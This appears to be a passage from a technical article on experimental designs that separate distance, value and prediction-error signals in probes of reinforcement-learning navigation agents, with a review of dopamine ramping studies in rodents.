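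If a task has both a discount and a penalty, the exchange rate is ln((kR + F)/(R + F)) / (−ln γ), where F is again c/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, even a small penalty of c = 0.01 means that doubling the reward is worth 40 steps, compared with 69 without the penalty.

Suppose a researcher fits a probe while the goal is worth two points, then uses it unchanged while the goal is worth one. If the probe depends only on V, its distance estimates should be 6.6 steps too long at γ = 0.9. The estimates should stay correct if the probe depends on a pure error term or calculates distance from a map, so this test can't distinguish between those two possibilities.

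Lowering the reward works better than raising it. Doubling the reward gives every square within 6.6 steps of the goal a higher value than any the probe was fitted on, and the formula gives negative distances for those squares.

### One trained agent that can see the reward

The reward has to vary between episodes for a single trained agent, and the agent has to be able to tell how large the reward is. A suitable task would draw a new maze for each episode and, independently, a goal reward of either 1 or 1.88 points. A coloured border around the image would show which reward applies. Each maze has only one goal, so the shortest route is best with either reward. The actor can therefore ignore the border, but the critic needs it to predict value accurately.

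At γ = 0.9, the difference between 1 and 1.88 points is worth exactly six steps, which makes it easy to match states. The researcher fits the distance probe on episodes with the higher reward, freezes it, and then tests it at both:

| Goal's reward | Path distance | Value | Decoded distance if the signal is V | Decoded distance if the signal is distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.88 | 5 | 1.11 | 5 | 5 |
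| 1.88 | 11 | 0.59 | 11 | 11 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.59 | 11 | 5 |

A one-point goal five steps away has the same value as a 1.88-point goal eleven steps away, and the same distance as a 1.88-point goal five steps away. Fitting the probe at both reward levels would fail to separate distance from value, because a flexible probe could recover distance from V by using the border colour to correct for the reward.

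A real critic may not follow the formula exactly, so the prediction should use the critic's measured output. The researcher can fit the curve g(V) at the higher reward, then apply it to the critic's V at the lower reward. If halving the reward lowers V by only a third, the predicted mistake is 3.8 steps, not the 6.6 that the formula gives.

The probe doesn't have to be very accurate, because the prediction is about its average error. If individual errors have a standard deviation of three steps, the standard error of their mean over 400 mazes is about 0.15 steps. At γ = 0.99, the experimenter should use a much smaller change in reward, because a 10% difference already changes the value as much as 9.5 steps of distance.

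The border could also disturb the probe simply by changing the network's input. The experimenter can measure this effect by training the agent with two border colours for each reward. If the probe's output differs between two colours that stand for the same reward, the difference is not due to value.

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, studied a robot-control model that receives camera images and a written instruction. A linear probe explained 95% of the variance in the fraction of the task remaining. The researchers then kept the probe frozen and named a different object in the instruction, without changing the images. The probe's output barely moved, although progress on the new task should have been different, so the probe had probably relied on the images alone. In the reward test, by contrast, a probe for distance should not respond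 to the change in reward.

A network can learn to use a reward cue. Shuvaev, Tran and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks with motivation*, trained agents in a 6 × 6 grid divided into four rooms, each with its own resource, such as food or water. One input gave the agent's position and another gave the current reward for each resource. A room's reward dropped to zero when the agent collected it, then grew by one point per step up to a ceiling. With a high ceiling, the agents learned to tour all four rooms. When the researchers suppressed the reward input, only one of 41 networks learned the tour. They did not probe the networks for distance.

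If the probe makes the full predicted mistake in the cued-reward test, it almost certainly depends on V. A partial mistake suggests that it depends on both V and something else. If it makes no mistake, the result is harder to interpret, because the critic might compute γ<sup>d</sup> in an early layer and multiply it by the reward later to output R·γ<sup>d</sup>. A probe on the early layer would then stay correct at every reward, even though the critic computed γ<sup>d</sup> only to predict value.

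### Why separately trained agents are weaker evidence

Training one agent with a one-point goal and another with a two-point goal would be simpler, but it wouldn't show whether a probe relies on distance or value. The units of two separately trained networks don't correspond, so the researcher would have to fit a new probe to each. If the value signal in one agent is twice as large, its probe can use weights half the size. Both probes would then give correct distances even if they used only V.

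Many training methods also remove the reward's scale before it reaches the trunk. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) introduced Pop-Art, which shifts and rescales the critic's targets using statistics learned from the data. The network learns the normalised targets, and a final step converts its output back to the original units. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) applied the same normalisation to the actor's updates. With both normalised, the trunk receives much the same training whether the goal is worth one point or a thousand.

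Switching off this normalisation may not be enough. Adam, a widely used method for updating a network's weights, divides each weight's update by an estimate of how much its gradient has recently varied. According to *Return-based Scaling* (2021), this seems to cancel much of the difference in scale. A cued-reward agent can use Pop-Art safely as long as all reward levels share one set of statistics, because this preserves the ratio between their values.

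Reward size can also determine whether an agent learns at all. Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, multiplied the rewards in a simple ball-catching game by 1,000. On a scale where random play scores 0 and ideal play scores 1, a standard actor-critic agent scored 0.002 without Pop-Art and 0.996 with it. A difference between probes on two such agents could reflect only their difference in skill.

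Retraining one agent on a new reward doesn't help much either. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that agents trained in two stages still valued features of the first goal after the second stage, even when those features no longer affected the reward.

### Probability, terrain and discounting

An experimenter can also make the reward uncertain instead of changing its size. If the goal gives reward R with probability p and the episode ends either way, the value is pR·γ<sup>d</sup>. At γ = 0.9, cutting p from 1 to 0.5 therefore lowers the value as much as 6.6 extra steps would, just as halving R does. A goal that gives two points half the time has the same value as a goal at the same distance that always gives one point, so a probe that depends on V should give the same output for both.

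Terrain with a penalty changes the value of a route without changing its length. Suppose three of the seven steps in the opening maze cross mud, which subtracts an extra point per step but doesn't slow the agent down. The value at the start is then 10 − 7 − 3 = 0, the same as ten steps from the goal on dry ground. The output of a probe that depends on V would start at ten, fall by two with each muddy step, and match the true distance once the agent was past the mud.

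That pattern would be hard to explain by a cue that changes the network's input in the same way throughout the episode. It is weaker evidence against an error term, because a controller could be reducing a gap measured in total penalty instead of steps. The penalty for crossing the mud also has to be small enough that a detour isn't worthwhile. Shuvaev and colleagues trained a network on a related task, in which an agent visited cities along roads and received a penalty proportional to the length of each road. It took the shortest route in 82% of tests. In such a task, the number of moves left and the total penalty left can differ widely, and a researcher could probe for both.

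A cue can also set the discount factor. *Gamma-Nets* (2019) describes a value network that takes γ as an input and trains on many discount factors at once. If a researcher fits a probe at one discount factor and tests it at another, γ′, a probe that depends on V will output

d × ln γ′ / ln γ

At γ = 0.9 and γ′ = 0.95, this comes to about half the true distance, so a goal 20 steps away would seem to be 9.7 steps away. The shortest route is still the best one. This variant can detect a critic that computes γ<sup>d</sup> before multiplying by the reward, because γ<sup>d</sup> itself changes, but not one that starts from a plain count of the remaining steps. Neither cue would change that count, and only its effect on the agent's moves could distinguish it from an error term.

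### Worthless goals and places to avoid

If the goal's reward falls to zero in a task with discounting and no step penalty, the value V is zero everywhere. A probe that depends on V should then output a distance at least as large as any it was fitted on. With a step penalty, the experimenter also has to stop the goal from ending the episode. Otherwise, reaching the goal still stops the penalties, so the agent has a reason to go there and V keeps its usual slope.

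An agent has no reason to approach a worthless goal. A controller might drop the goal as its target, and the error term would then disappear along with the value. A distance signal that survives is more informative than one that disappears, because an accurate V can't be producing it. The signal could be a map, or an error term that the agent still acts on out of habit.

Psychologists use the same manipulation, called *devaluation*, to detect habits. The review *Predictive representations* (2024) describes experiments in which a rat learns to press a lever for food and the experimenter then makes the food less desirable, for instance by letting the rat eat its fill. Moderately trained rats then tend to press less, but extensively trained rats often keep pressing. If an artificial agent's weights are frozen and it gets no cue that the goal has lost its reward, its V remains a cached value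 and the probe's output shouldn't change.

An experimenter can also make the goal square a place to avoid, using a cue that changes its reward from +1 to −1. If moves sometimes slip, even a careful agent risks landing on the square when it is nearby, so value now rises with distance. As the agent moved away, a linear probe that depends on V would give shorter distances, while a signal for distance itself would still rise, even though the agent would now be acting to increase that distance.

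In another experiment by Shuvaev and colleagues, a network predicted rewards in a task where a tone signaled either a drop of water or an unpleasant puff of air. Its value estimate fell slightly during the wait for a puff, because the punishment was discounted less as it got closer. The network could not act, so attempts to escape the puff do not complicate the result.

### Rewards that make the value flat

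A different change to the rewards can make the value the same at every distance from the goal without changing the best route. Extra rewards often do change the best route, however. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a simulated bicycle that earned a reward for riding towards its goal but received no penalty for riding away. It learned to circle its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

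Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to avoid this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and adds the following to the reward for moving from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains extra reward by moving to a higher potential and loses it on the way back. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that the discounted extra rewards over an episode of T steps cancel except for γ<sup>T</sup>Φ(s<sub>T</sub>) − Φ(s<sub>0</sub>). *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the potential must be zero once the episode has ended. That leaves only −Φ(s<sub>0</sub>), which the agent's moves can't affect.

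This *potential-based shaping* lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the state's value becomes V − Φ while the advantages and the best policy stay the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to preserve the best policy in every environment.

Klassen points out that if the designer sets Φ equal to the best possible value, the new best value is zero everywhere. Seven steps from the goal in the opening maze, the potential is 3. A step towards the goal then earns −1 + 4 − 3 = 0 points, and a step back earns −1 + 2 − 3 = −2. On arrival, the loss of the goal square's potential cancels the ten-point reward. The shortest route is still the best one, but an accurate V contains no information about distance.

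Shaping normally requires training a new agent and fitting a new probe. Refitting the probe is less of a problem here because V is constant, and no choice of weights can recover the distance from a constant. If the distance can still be decoded, the probe is not getting it from V.

The result is cleanest in a task with step penalties and no discount. With discounting and no penalty, the shaped reward for a step back is −R·γ<sup>d</sup>·(1 − γ²), which still varies with distance. The value is flat only for an agent that makes no mistakes. In a long corridor, an agent that steps the wrong way 10% of the time needs 1.25 steps per square on average. Its value still falls by 0.25 points for each square farther from the goal, compared with 1.25 without shaping, so the researcher should check that the critic's output is flat.

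Shaping also changes what the network has to learn. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several algorithms that learn action values, shaping produces the same updates as starting those values at the potential. If the potential is the best possible value, the critic has nothing left to learn. The actor also learns more easily, because each reward immediately shows whether the move was right. *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (2019) identifies this easier matching of rewards to actions as the real advantage of shaping. If the distance signal disappears under shaping, it may have been a value estimate, or the agent may have learned the right turns without comparing its position with the goal's.

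Giving a single agent a cue that indicates whether shaped or ordinary rewards apply could reduce this ambiguity. In ordinary episodes V is 10 − d, so a distance probe fitted on them might depend on V. If it did, it would output ten steps everywhere in shaped episodes, where V is 0.

### When more is at stake

A controller may respond more strongly when the goal is worth more, so a signal that changes with the reward could still belong to a controller. When the weight on error quadrupled in the one-number controller, its *gain*, the multiplier that turns an error into a correction, rose by a factor of 1.34.

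If a probe picked up the correction instead of the error, its distances would therefore be 1.34 times too long after the increase. A value estimate produces a different pattern. Suppose the researcher fits the probe with a one-point goal at γ = 0.9 and then raises the reward to 1.88 points, and suppose this also raises the controller's gain by 1.34:

| True distance | Decoded from V | Decoded from the error | Decoded from error × gain |
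|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 10 | 13.4 |
| 20 | 14 | 20 | 26.8 |
| 30 | 24 | 30 | 40.2 |

If the signal is V, the higher reward reduces the decoded distance by six steps, however far the agent is from the goal. A higher gain multiplies the decoded distance, so the increase grows with distance and is zero at the goal. The cued discount is less useful for this comparison because it also multiplies the decoded distance.

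The two patterns coincide if the controller measures closeness with a quantity that decays exponentially with distance, such as γ<sup>d</sup>, and multiplies it by a gain proportional to the reward. The product has the same formula as a discounted value, so no change in reward could distinguish the two patterns. The signal would then be a value estimate that also controls the agent.

More decisive behaviour at a higher reward doesn't favour either explanation. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) notes that multiplying all rewards by a positive number leaves the best policy unchanged in Q-learning without regularisation, but many agents also receive a bonus for acting randomly. Seven steps from a one-point goal, the agent in the earlier example stepped towards the goal rather than away from it 71% of the time. With a two-point goal it would do so 86% of the time, purely because the difference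 in value between the two steps had doubled. The experimenter can keep such changes out of the comparison by moving the agent along the same recorded routes at every reward level.

### The closest experiments so far

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have changed the size of the reward in a trained navigation agent and tested a fixed distance probe on it. Luo and colleagues, for example, defined the value of a move in their grid task as the path distance that would remain after it, so value could not change while distance stayed the same.

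Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, came closer by removing the reward. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, without a critic to predict the best move in an unfamiliar maze from a record of earlier exploration. In 5 × 5 grids, a linear probe could decode value accurately, and even more accurately when Fang and Rajan defined value by straight-line distance. They concluded that the signal reflected the layout of the grid, not a prediction of reward. The network seemed to compare its position with the goal's and head toward it, which is close to the error reading.

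Removing the reward from the record hardly changed the match between the network's activity and the layout of the grid. The reward affected the activity more in branching mazes. But without a reward in the record, the network also had no information about where the goal was, so the comparison tests whether the map depends on reward, but not whether a distance signal depends on what the goal is worth.

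The Sokoban agent shows that a network can prefer short routes without a signal that follows the value formula. Taufeeque and colleagues found units that mark the squares along the planned paths of the boxes and the agent. These units resemble action values in some ways. If they followed the value formula, the penalty of 0.1 points per step would have made their activity weaker for longer paths, but it did not. The agent favoured short paths because its plans grew a few squares at a time, so a shorter path usually connected a box to its target first.

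Taufeeque and colleagues think the critic probably estimates value by counting the active squares. A distance probe could count them too, and its output would probably stay the same if the reward changed, even though the signal would come from a plan, not an error term.

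## Detours and blocked paths

An experimenter can also change the route without changing the reward. Suppose an agent is four squares to the left of its goal, with nothing in between. The goal is worth one point, γ is 0.9, and there is no step penalty. A wall then appears right in front of the agent. The shortest route is now three squares up, four across and three down, or ten steps.

An accurate value falls from 0.656 to 0.349. A straight-line error term stays at 4, while one measured along the route rises to 10. A cached value stays at 0.656 until experience corrects it. The table also shows the output of a distance probe that the researcher fitted while the route was open and then left unchanged.

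| What the probe depends on | Signal before the wall | Signal just after | Decoded distance just after | Decoded distance after much more experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line error | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Path-based error | 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Accurate value | 0.656 | 0.349 | 10 | 10 |
| Cached value | 0.656 | 0.656 | 4 | 10 |
| Map of both positions | None | None | 4 | 4 |

The last row would change to 10 if the network also encoded the wall and the researcher had fitted the probe on many mazes with different walls.

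On the detour, straight-line distance to the goal differs from path distance. An agent that only reduced its straight-line distance would keep pushing against the wall, because the first step up increases that distance.

However, a path-based error and an accurate value both give a decoded distance of 10, because the value depends only on the length of the route. Luo and colleagues' language-model probe tracked detours around known obstacles, so it is evidence against a straight-line signal but not against a value estimate.

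### Longer routes with the same value

To separate value from path distance, the experimenter can add the wall and raise the reward at the same time. At this discount, 1.88 points instead of one offsets six extra steps, so the value returns to 0.656 even though the path has grown from 4 to 10. The agent needs a cue that indicates the reward, such as the coloured border described earlier. A fixed probe should then output these distances:

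| Condition | If it depends on straight-line error | If it depends on path-based error | If it depends on accurate value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open route, one point | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Wall, one point | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Wall, 1.88 points | 4 | 10 | 4 |

The experiment needs all three conditions, because either a straight-line error or a value estimate could produce an output of 4 in the last one. With a real critic, the experimenter should try several rewards and use the one that returns the critic's measured output to its original level.

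Two routes of equal length can also differ in risk. Suppose a second ten-step detour crosses three crumbling squares, each with a 10% chance of ending the episode without a reward. The agent survives the crossing 73% of the time, so its value at the start of this detour is 0.254, the same as for a safe route of 13 steps. The experimenter can close one detour at a time to make the agent take the other. A path-based error would be 10 on both detours, unless the controller also counts danger as part of the error.

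Some barriers go away by themselves, and the value then depends on how long that takes. *OSCAR* (2026) describes robots that decide whether to wait at an obstruction or take another route. They learn from past episodes how long each kind of obstacle tends to stay, and they wait at most 300 seconds for a person but up to 1,000 for a chair. If the wall in the worked example were a person with an even chance of leaving at every step, waiting would be worth 0.537, compared with 0.349 for the detour. A value of 0.537 corresponds to a distance of about six steps. A route planner would return 4 if it ignored the person and 10 if it treated the person as a wall.

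If an obstacle has only a 5% chance of leaving at each step, waiting is worth 0.204, so the agent should take the detour. The mazes in *HRM-Agent* (2025) contain five doors that open and close at random with the same probability. Sometimes they block every route to the goal and the agent has to wait. The path distance is then infinite, but the value is still finite. If a closed door is the only obstacle on a four-step route, and it stays open once it opens, the value is again 0.204, equivalent to a distance of about 15 steps. If a probe gave a distance of about 15 steps here, and fewer for doors that open more often, its output would be hard to explain as a path-based error.

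### Timing the response to a sudden barrier

The speed at which a value changes after a path is blocked can reveal that it is cached. Suppose a critic stores one number per square and, after each move, shifts that number halfway towards the latest evidence. When the agent pushes against the wall, the evidence is 0.9 times the current value, so each failed move lowers the value by 5%. The value takes about 12 failed moves to fall from 0.656 to 0.349. Squares further back along the old route keep their values until the agent walks through them again.

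Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, simulated this problem. Their agents learned a route to a reward and were then repeatedly placed right beside a new barrier, so they learned about it only there. Back at the start, an agent with cached values still preferred the old route. So did an agent with a *successor representation*, which stores how often the agent expects to visit each future square and combines this with the reward there. An agent that had learned the result of each individual move, and recalculated the values from those, chose the detour immediately. No choice of parameters made the first two agents choose the detour.

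A successor representation can adjust at once to some changes in reward, because it stores rewards separately from expected visits. An agent that passes a reward test but fails a barrier test may therefore be using a successor representation.

A trained network may not need to relearn anything when a wall appears. If it has trained on many mazes and receives the walls as input, its critic can output a new value on the next pass, even with frozen weights. *Cognitive Mapping and Planning for Visual Navigation* (2017) gives an early example, in which a navigation network's value map changed as the agent discovered that its expected path was impassable. That network had a built-in module for calculating values. A fast response rules out a cached value, but the network could still be using an accurate value, a path-based error or a map.

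Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) added walls during episodes for a Sokoban agent that had no built-in planner. They used linear probes to decode the direction in which the agent would next push a box from each square. When a new wall blocked an obvious route between a box and a target, the decoded plan changed to another route, although the agent had not trained on levels like this. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* reports these results as individual examples, without a success rate, and the probes decoded plans rather than distance.

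The agent is well suited to a timing experiment because its network runs three rounds of computation for every move. A researcher could record the decoded distance, the critic's output and the preferred action after each round. Bush and colleagues found that plans often grew over several rounds, so a distance signal based on a plan might take several rounds to change from 4 to 10.

If the agent turns onto the detour while the decoded distance is still 4, a later change in that signal cannot have caused the turn. A change before the turn is weaker evidence, because another part of the network could have caused both. In a network that has no memory and processes each observation in a single pass, all three measurements change at the same step, so their timing can't separate them.

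An outdated map can delay an agent's response as much as a cached value can, so a slow response doesn't prove that the value is cached. In *Flexible navigation with neuromodulated cognitive maps*, Danieli and Lepperød (2026) simulated an agent that plans routes on an internal map and has no critic. It cannot see, so it detects walls only by bumping into them. When a wall appeared after 5,000 time steps, collisions rose sharply and the agent collected fewer rewards until contact with the wall had updated the map. In 9 of 64 runs, it never got back to the reward.

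Removing a wall is a useful companion test. An agent used to the ten-step detour can't learn from a collision that the four-step route is open again. If it can't see the opening and never explores, its cached value will stay at 0.349 indefinitely. An agent that can see the opening and takes it into account should switch to the short route at once.

### Whether the agent knows about the barrier

True path distance is the wrong label if the agent has not yet seen the wall. An agent that uses its observations perfectly would still expect a four-step route and a value of 0.656. Luo and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating distances on the part of the map the agent had seen and treating unseen squares as free. *UrbanGround* (2026), a test of navigation in a simulated city, notifies the agent when a road closes during its journey and marks the closure on the map.

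Janny and colleagues describe a case of "tunnel vision" in which a robot tried a blocked route even though the obstruction was clearly visible from its starting position. They also trained a probe to reconstruct a map of free space, three metres on each side, from the robot's memory. Researchers could use a similar probe to check whether a network represents a barrier before interpreting its distance signal.

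The agent also has to remember the barrier once it is out of sight. When Janny and colleagues erased their robot's memory every three seconds, its success rate fell from 100% to 75%, and it lost track of where it had already searched. *Constructing future behavior in the hippocampal formation through composition and replay* compares two simulated agents that had come across a wall before they found the reward. The one that had stored the wall could plan around it from anywhere, while the other had to find the wall again first.

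If the network encodes the wall but the decoded distance stays at 4, the signal could be a straight-line error, a cached value, or a map that the probe reads without using the walls. If the critic's output falls to 0.349 while the decoded distance stays at 4, the probe doesn't depend on V. If both stay the same, the experimenter can let the agent keep learning in the altered maze. A cached value should then gradually change to match the detour, unlike a straight-line error.

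The reward scheme can also make an accurate critic's value estimate almost insensitive to a wall. The robots in *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space* (2026) receive half a point for every metre they cut from the straight-line distance to the goal, plus five points for arriving, and lose 0.01 points per step. If each step in the worked example covers a metre, the progress rewards add up to about two points on either route, because the robot later regains any points it loses by moving away from the goal. Ignoring discounting, the detour lowers a value of about seven points by only 0.06.

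### Moving the agent instead of the wall

The experimenter could leave the wall in place and move the agent to the far side, two steps from the goal. The straight-line distance would drop from 4 to 2 and the path distance from 10 to 2, while an accurate value would rise from 0.349 to 0.81. A cached value would also change at once, because the critic already has a number stored for the new square. Values stored by location would therefore produce a signal that responds immediately when the agent is moved but not when a wall is added, although an outdated map would do the same.

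Relocating the agent beside the goal also reveals whether a signal only counts steps, because the move would not change the count.

An agent that works out its position from its own movements can't detect that it has been teleported. Danieli and Lepperød teleported their agent after every reward, and each time they realigned its internal position signal with its map. Without this correction, the decoded distance might stay the same after a teleport simply because the agent's position estimate is wrong.

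*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) used a milder version of the test, starting agents closer to the goal at several stages of training. The agents headed for the nearest region that the critic represented as similar to the goal, even when a shorter path to the goal was available. Such regions would be good places to test a distance probe. If its output fell almost to zero there, the signal would be tracking the critic's learned similarity to the goal rather than the length of the route.

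### A robot at a blocked door

Janny and colleagues ran the closest thing to a sudden-barrier test on a physical robot. They trained the robot's network in simulation for 500 million steps and ran 262 episodes in a real building. Three times a second, the network receives a camera image, depth readings and estimates of the robot's position, and outputs one of 28 combinations of speed and turning rate. The goal's coordinates are relative to the starting point, so the network has to track how far the robot has moved. The actor and critic read from the same memory.

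During training, an extra output learned to predict the goal's position relative to the robot, using correct answers from the simulator. The memory therefore contains the straight-line distance and direction to the goal by design, so a successful distance probe would show little. The robot failed all three attempts at a route much longer than the straight-line distance, where that direction was misleading, though poor planning could also explain the failures.

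The researchers recorded the blocked door in a single episode, during a demonstration in a crowded building. The robot chose the slightly longer of two routes to the goal, through a door, but people were in the way. It headed south to look for an alternative, and the critic's value estimate dropped. Then it tried to go north but met glass panels, and by this point the estimate was negative. When the robot gave up on going north and changed route, the estimate jumped. The robot went back to the blocked door, tried the other door and reached the goal, where the estimate settled at 2.5, the reward for success.

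The drop looks like the fall from 0.656 to 0.349 in the worked example, but this robot had trained with a progress reward, which can make the value rise with distance. Take the 0.25 m steps and the discount factor of 0.99 from the earlier calculation for a similar robot. Ten metres from the goal, the value is 9.6. If a barrier lengthens the route to 20 metres, the value depends on how the designers measure progress:

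- If their map includes the barrier, the robot has 20 metres of progress to collect, and the value rises to 14.4.
- If their map leaves the barrier out, and the robot first has to retreat five metres, the retreat counts as negative progress. The value falls to 5.3, then climbs to 12.2 by the time the robot stops retreating.

It is unclear which case the critic's training prepared it for. The simulator used scans of buildings, presumably without crowds, so the critic may have treated the people as a dead end. In training, the robot would have lost progress by going further into a dead end and gained progress by backing out. That fits the jump in the estimate when the robot changed route, which Janny and colleagues also interpret as the expectation of a long series of positive rewards.

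Distance alone does not easily explain the negative estimate. If a robot eventually reaches the goal, its undiscounted progress rewards add up to its current path distance, whatever route it takes. From ten metres away, it would collect 12.5 points minus 0.01 per step, so it would need more than 1,250 steps, or about seven minutes, to end up below zero. The critic may have been predicting failure, repeated collisions, or an immediate loss of progress that outweighed the discounted rewards to come. It may also have been wrong in an unfamiliar situation.

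One episode shows that the value estimate can change abruptly when the robot changes route, even though its distance from the goal has hardly changed. It doesn't show how often this happens, and the researchers identified the robot's decisions afterwards from its movements. It also doesn't show that the estimate caused the change of route. The actor doesn't receive the critic's output, so a change in their shared memory could have caused both the new estimate and the new route.

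A controlled experiment would start the robot from the same place many times and close the door in a random half of the runs. When the robot detects the closed door, its straight-line distance to the goal is the same as at that point in the open-door runs, so the output that predicts the goal's position should not change. To predict how the critic's estimate should change, the experimenter would first have to measure in simulation how much reward robots collect after meeting a closed door, because the progress reward could raise or lower an accurate value estimate.

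## Experiments on animals that separated distance from value

Neuroscientists met the same ambiguity in rats. Neurons in the midbrain release the chemical *dopamine* into other regions, including the *striatum*, a deep brain structure important for learning from reward. Classic recordings showed short bursts of dopamine after a surprising reward or a cue that predicted one. But in *Prolonged dopamine signalling in striatum signals proximity and value of distant rewards*, Howe, Tierney and colleagues (2013) found that dopamine in the striatum often climbed steadily as rats ran through a maze towards chocolate milk, until they arrived. The climb could have reflected a shrinking distance or a growing expectation of reward.

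### Longer mazes and larger rewards

Nine rats ran in a T-shaped maze, where a tone indicated which arm held the milk. Sensors in the striatum measured dopamine ten times a second. Gradual rises in dopamine, called *ramps*, appeared in the lower, inner part of the striatum in 75% of sessions.

Howe and colleagues first checked whether the signal tracked elapsed time, in which case it would have peaked higher on slower runs. Across 2,273 runs, the correlation between run duration and peak signal was almost exactly zero. When a rat paused on the way, the signal stayed level or dipped slightly.

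Three rats then trained in a longer, M-shaped maze. The ramp extended over the extra distance and peaked at nearly the same level, so it did not rise by a fixed amount per metre.

The researchers also put different amounts of milk at the two ends of a maze. The ramp was larger towards the larger reward, and when they swapped the amounts, it became larger towards the other end, sometimes within a few trials. The cleanest comparison used an S-shaped maze, where runs in both directions had the same length and sequence of turns. The ramp was still larger towards the larger reward, so distance alone could not explain it. Only two rats ran this maze. Rats also generally ran slightly faster towards larger rewards, but Howe and colleagues thought the difference too small to account for the result.

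### Why a prediction error can ramp too

If distance alone can't explain the ramps, value is the obvious alternative. But the leading theory of dopamine held that it signals a prediction error like the one that trains a critic. Lloyd and Dayan (2015), in *Tamping Ramping*, give the standard formula, in which δ is the error for a move from state s to state s′ that earns reward r:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

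The ramp is puzzling on this theory because a rat that has learned the maze should show no prediction error on the way to the goal. With γ at 0.9, the value is 0.478 seven squares from a one-point goal and 0.531 one square closer. Since 0.9 × 0.531 is 0.478, the error is zero, and the same is true at every square.

In *Striatal dopamine ramping may indicate flexible reinforcement learning with forgetting* (Morita and Kato, 2014), learned values fade a little between runs. Only positive prediction errors can restore them, so these errors continue on each run even after the values settle at the level where the gain from learning equals the loss from forgetting.

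If α is the learning rate and κ is the fraction of a value that survives each run, every step back from the goal multiplies the settled value by aγ instead of γ, where

a = ακ / (1 − κ(1 − α))

It follows from these equations that the error on entering a state before the goal is

δ = γ(1 − a) × the value of that state

The ramping error is therefore a scaled-down version of the value. In one of Morita and Kato's examples, a seven-state maze with α = 0.6, κ = 0.75 and a one-point reward, a is 0.64. The error rises from 0.03 at the second state to 0.36 at the goal. Without forgetting, it would be zero at both.

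At the goal, the prediction error is (1 − a)R regardless of maze length, and it doubles when the reward doubles. A prediction error can therefore reproduce both the equal peaks in the T and M mazes and the larger ramps for larger rewards. These results are evidence against a pure distance signal, but they can't distinguish value from prediction error.

Lloyd and Dayan explored other explanations. For the maze ramps, they proposed a signal similar to the average rate of reward, which would set how vigorously the animal moves. They also noted that the striatum might release extra dopamine without extra activity in the dopamine neurons, in which case the ramp might have no function.

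### Moving mice along a virtual track

Prediction error is approximately the rate at which value changes, so sudden movements can separate the two. *A unified framework for dopamine signals across timescales* (Kim, Malik and colleagues, 2019; published in *Cell* in 2020) used this difference. Mice with their heads held still watched a virtual track move past at a constant speed, whether or not they ran, and received a drop of water at the end.

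| Change to the track | If dopamine follows value | If dopamine follows prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump towards the goal | Steps up, then keeps rising | Spikes, with a larger spike for a longer jump |
| Five-second pause | Stays level | Falls to its baseline |
| Faster movement | Reaches the same peak | Reaches a higher peak |

For example, if value is 1 at the goal and falls by 10% per square, a jump from 20 squares away to 10 raises it from 0.122 to 0.349, a change of 0.227. An ordinary final step changes it by only 0.1. A signal for the rate of change should therefore be higher during the jump than on the final step, while a value signal should be highest at the goal.

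Activity in dopamine neurons' output fibres in the striatum spiked after long jumps, reaching on average 2.25 times the peak of the ordinary ramp. Short jumps to the same place produced a smaller spike, 1.35 times that peak. The signal fell to baseline during pauses, and it climbed higher when the track moved at double speed and not as high at half speed. Kim and colleagues found similar patterns when they measured dopamine itself, and when they replaced the track with a black bar that moved down a screen towards the reward position.

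They also tested the shape of the value curve with jumps of equal length from three starting points. The response was larger when the jump started closer to the goal, so value apparently rose more and more steeply on approach. If this curve is steep enough, a prediction error can ramp without forgetting.

A model based on prediction error fitted all the altered conditions better than one based on value. The two models fitted ordinary runs about equally well, so recordings without jumps or speed changes would not have distinguished between them.

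A distance signal would behave like a value signal in all three rows of the table. The evidence that reward mattered came from a separate experiment that varied the size of the water drop. Both the ramps and the responses to jumps were larger when the drop was larger.

The pause is the weakest test, because a mouse might have decided that the trial was over, which would also lower its value estimate. The results are also hard to reconcile with those from the rats, whose dopamine stayed high during pauses and whose peaks did not depend on running speed. The rats chose their own speed and when to stop, so those comparisons were less controlled, but a prediction-error account still has to explain the rat results.

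### Ramps during active navigation

Since the mice on the virtual track didn't have to navigate, *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal phasic and ramping reward prediction error* (Farrell, Lak and Saleem, 2022) used a task that required navigation. Eight mice ran on a treadmill that moved them through a virtual corridor, and they could earn sweetened water by licking inside an unmarked zone. If a mouse didn't lick there, it received the water at the end of the zone.

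Activity in midbrain dopamine neurons ramped up before the reward. The ramp grew steeper with training and was steeper on runs in which the mouse licked in the right place. Running speed doesn't explain the ramp, because the mice generally slowed down as they approached the reward zone.

Farrell and colleagues built a simulated learner that was uncertain about its position, and its prediction error also ramped. The simulation predicted that a run with a rising ramp would be followed by more licking in the correct zone on the next run, and the mice showed this pattern. This fits the idea that the ramp is a teaching signal, but the researchers did not alter the ramp, so something else could have caused both the ramp and the licking. The simulation also ramped early in training, when the mice showed barely any ramp. The experiment supports the prediction-error account but does not directly test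 it against value, because it did not vary the reward's size or move the mice suddenly.

### Moving barriers and changing odds

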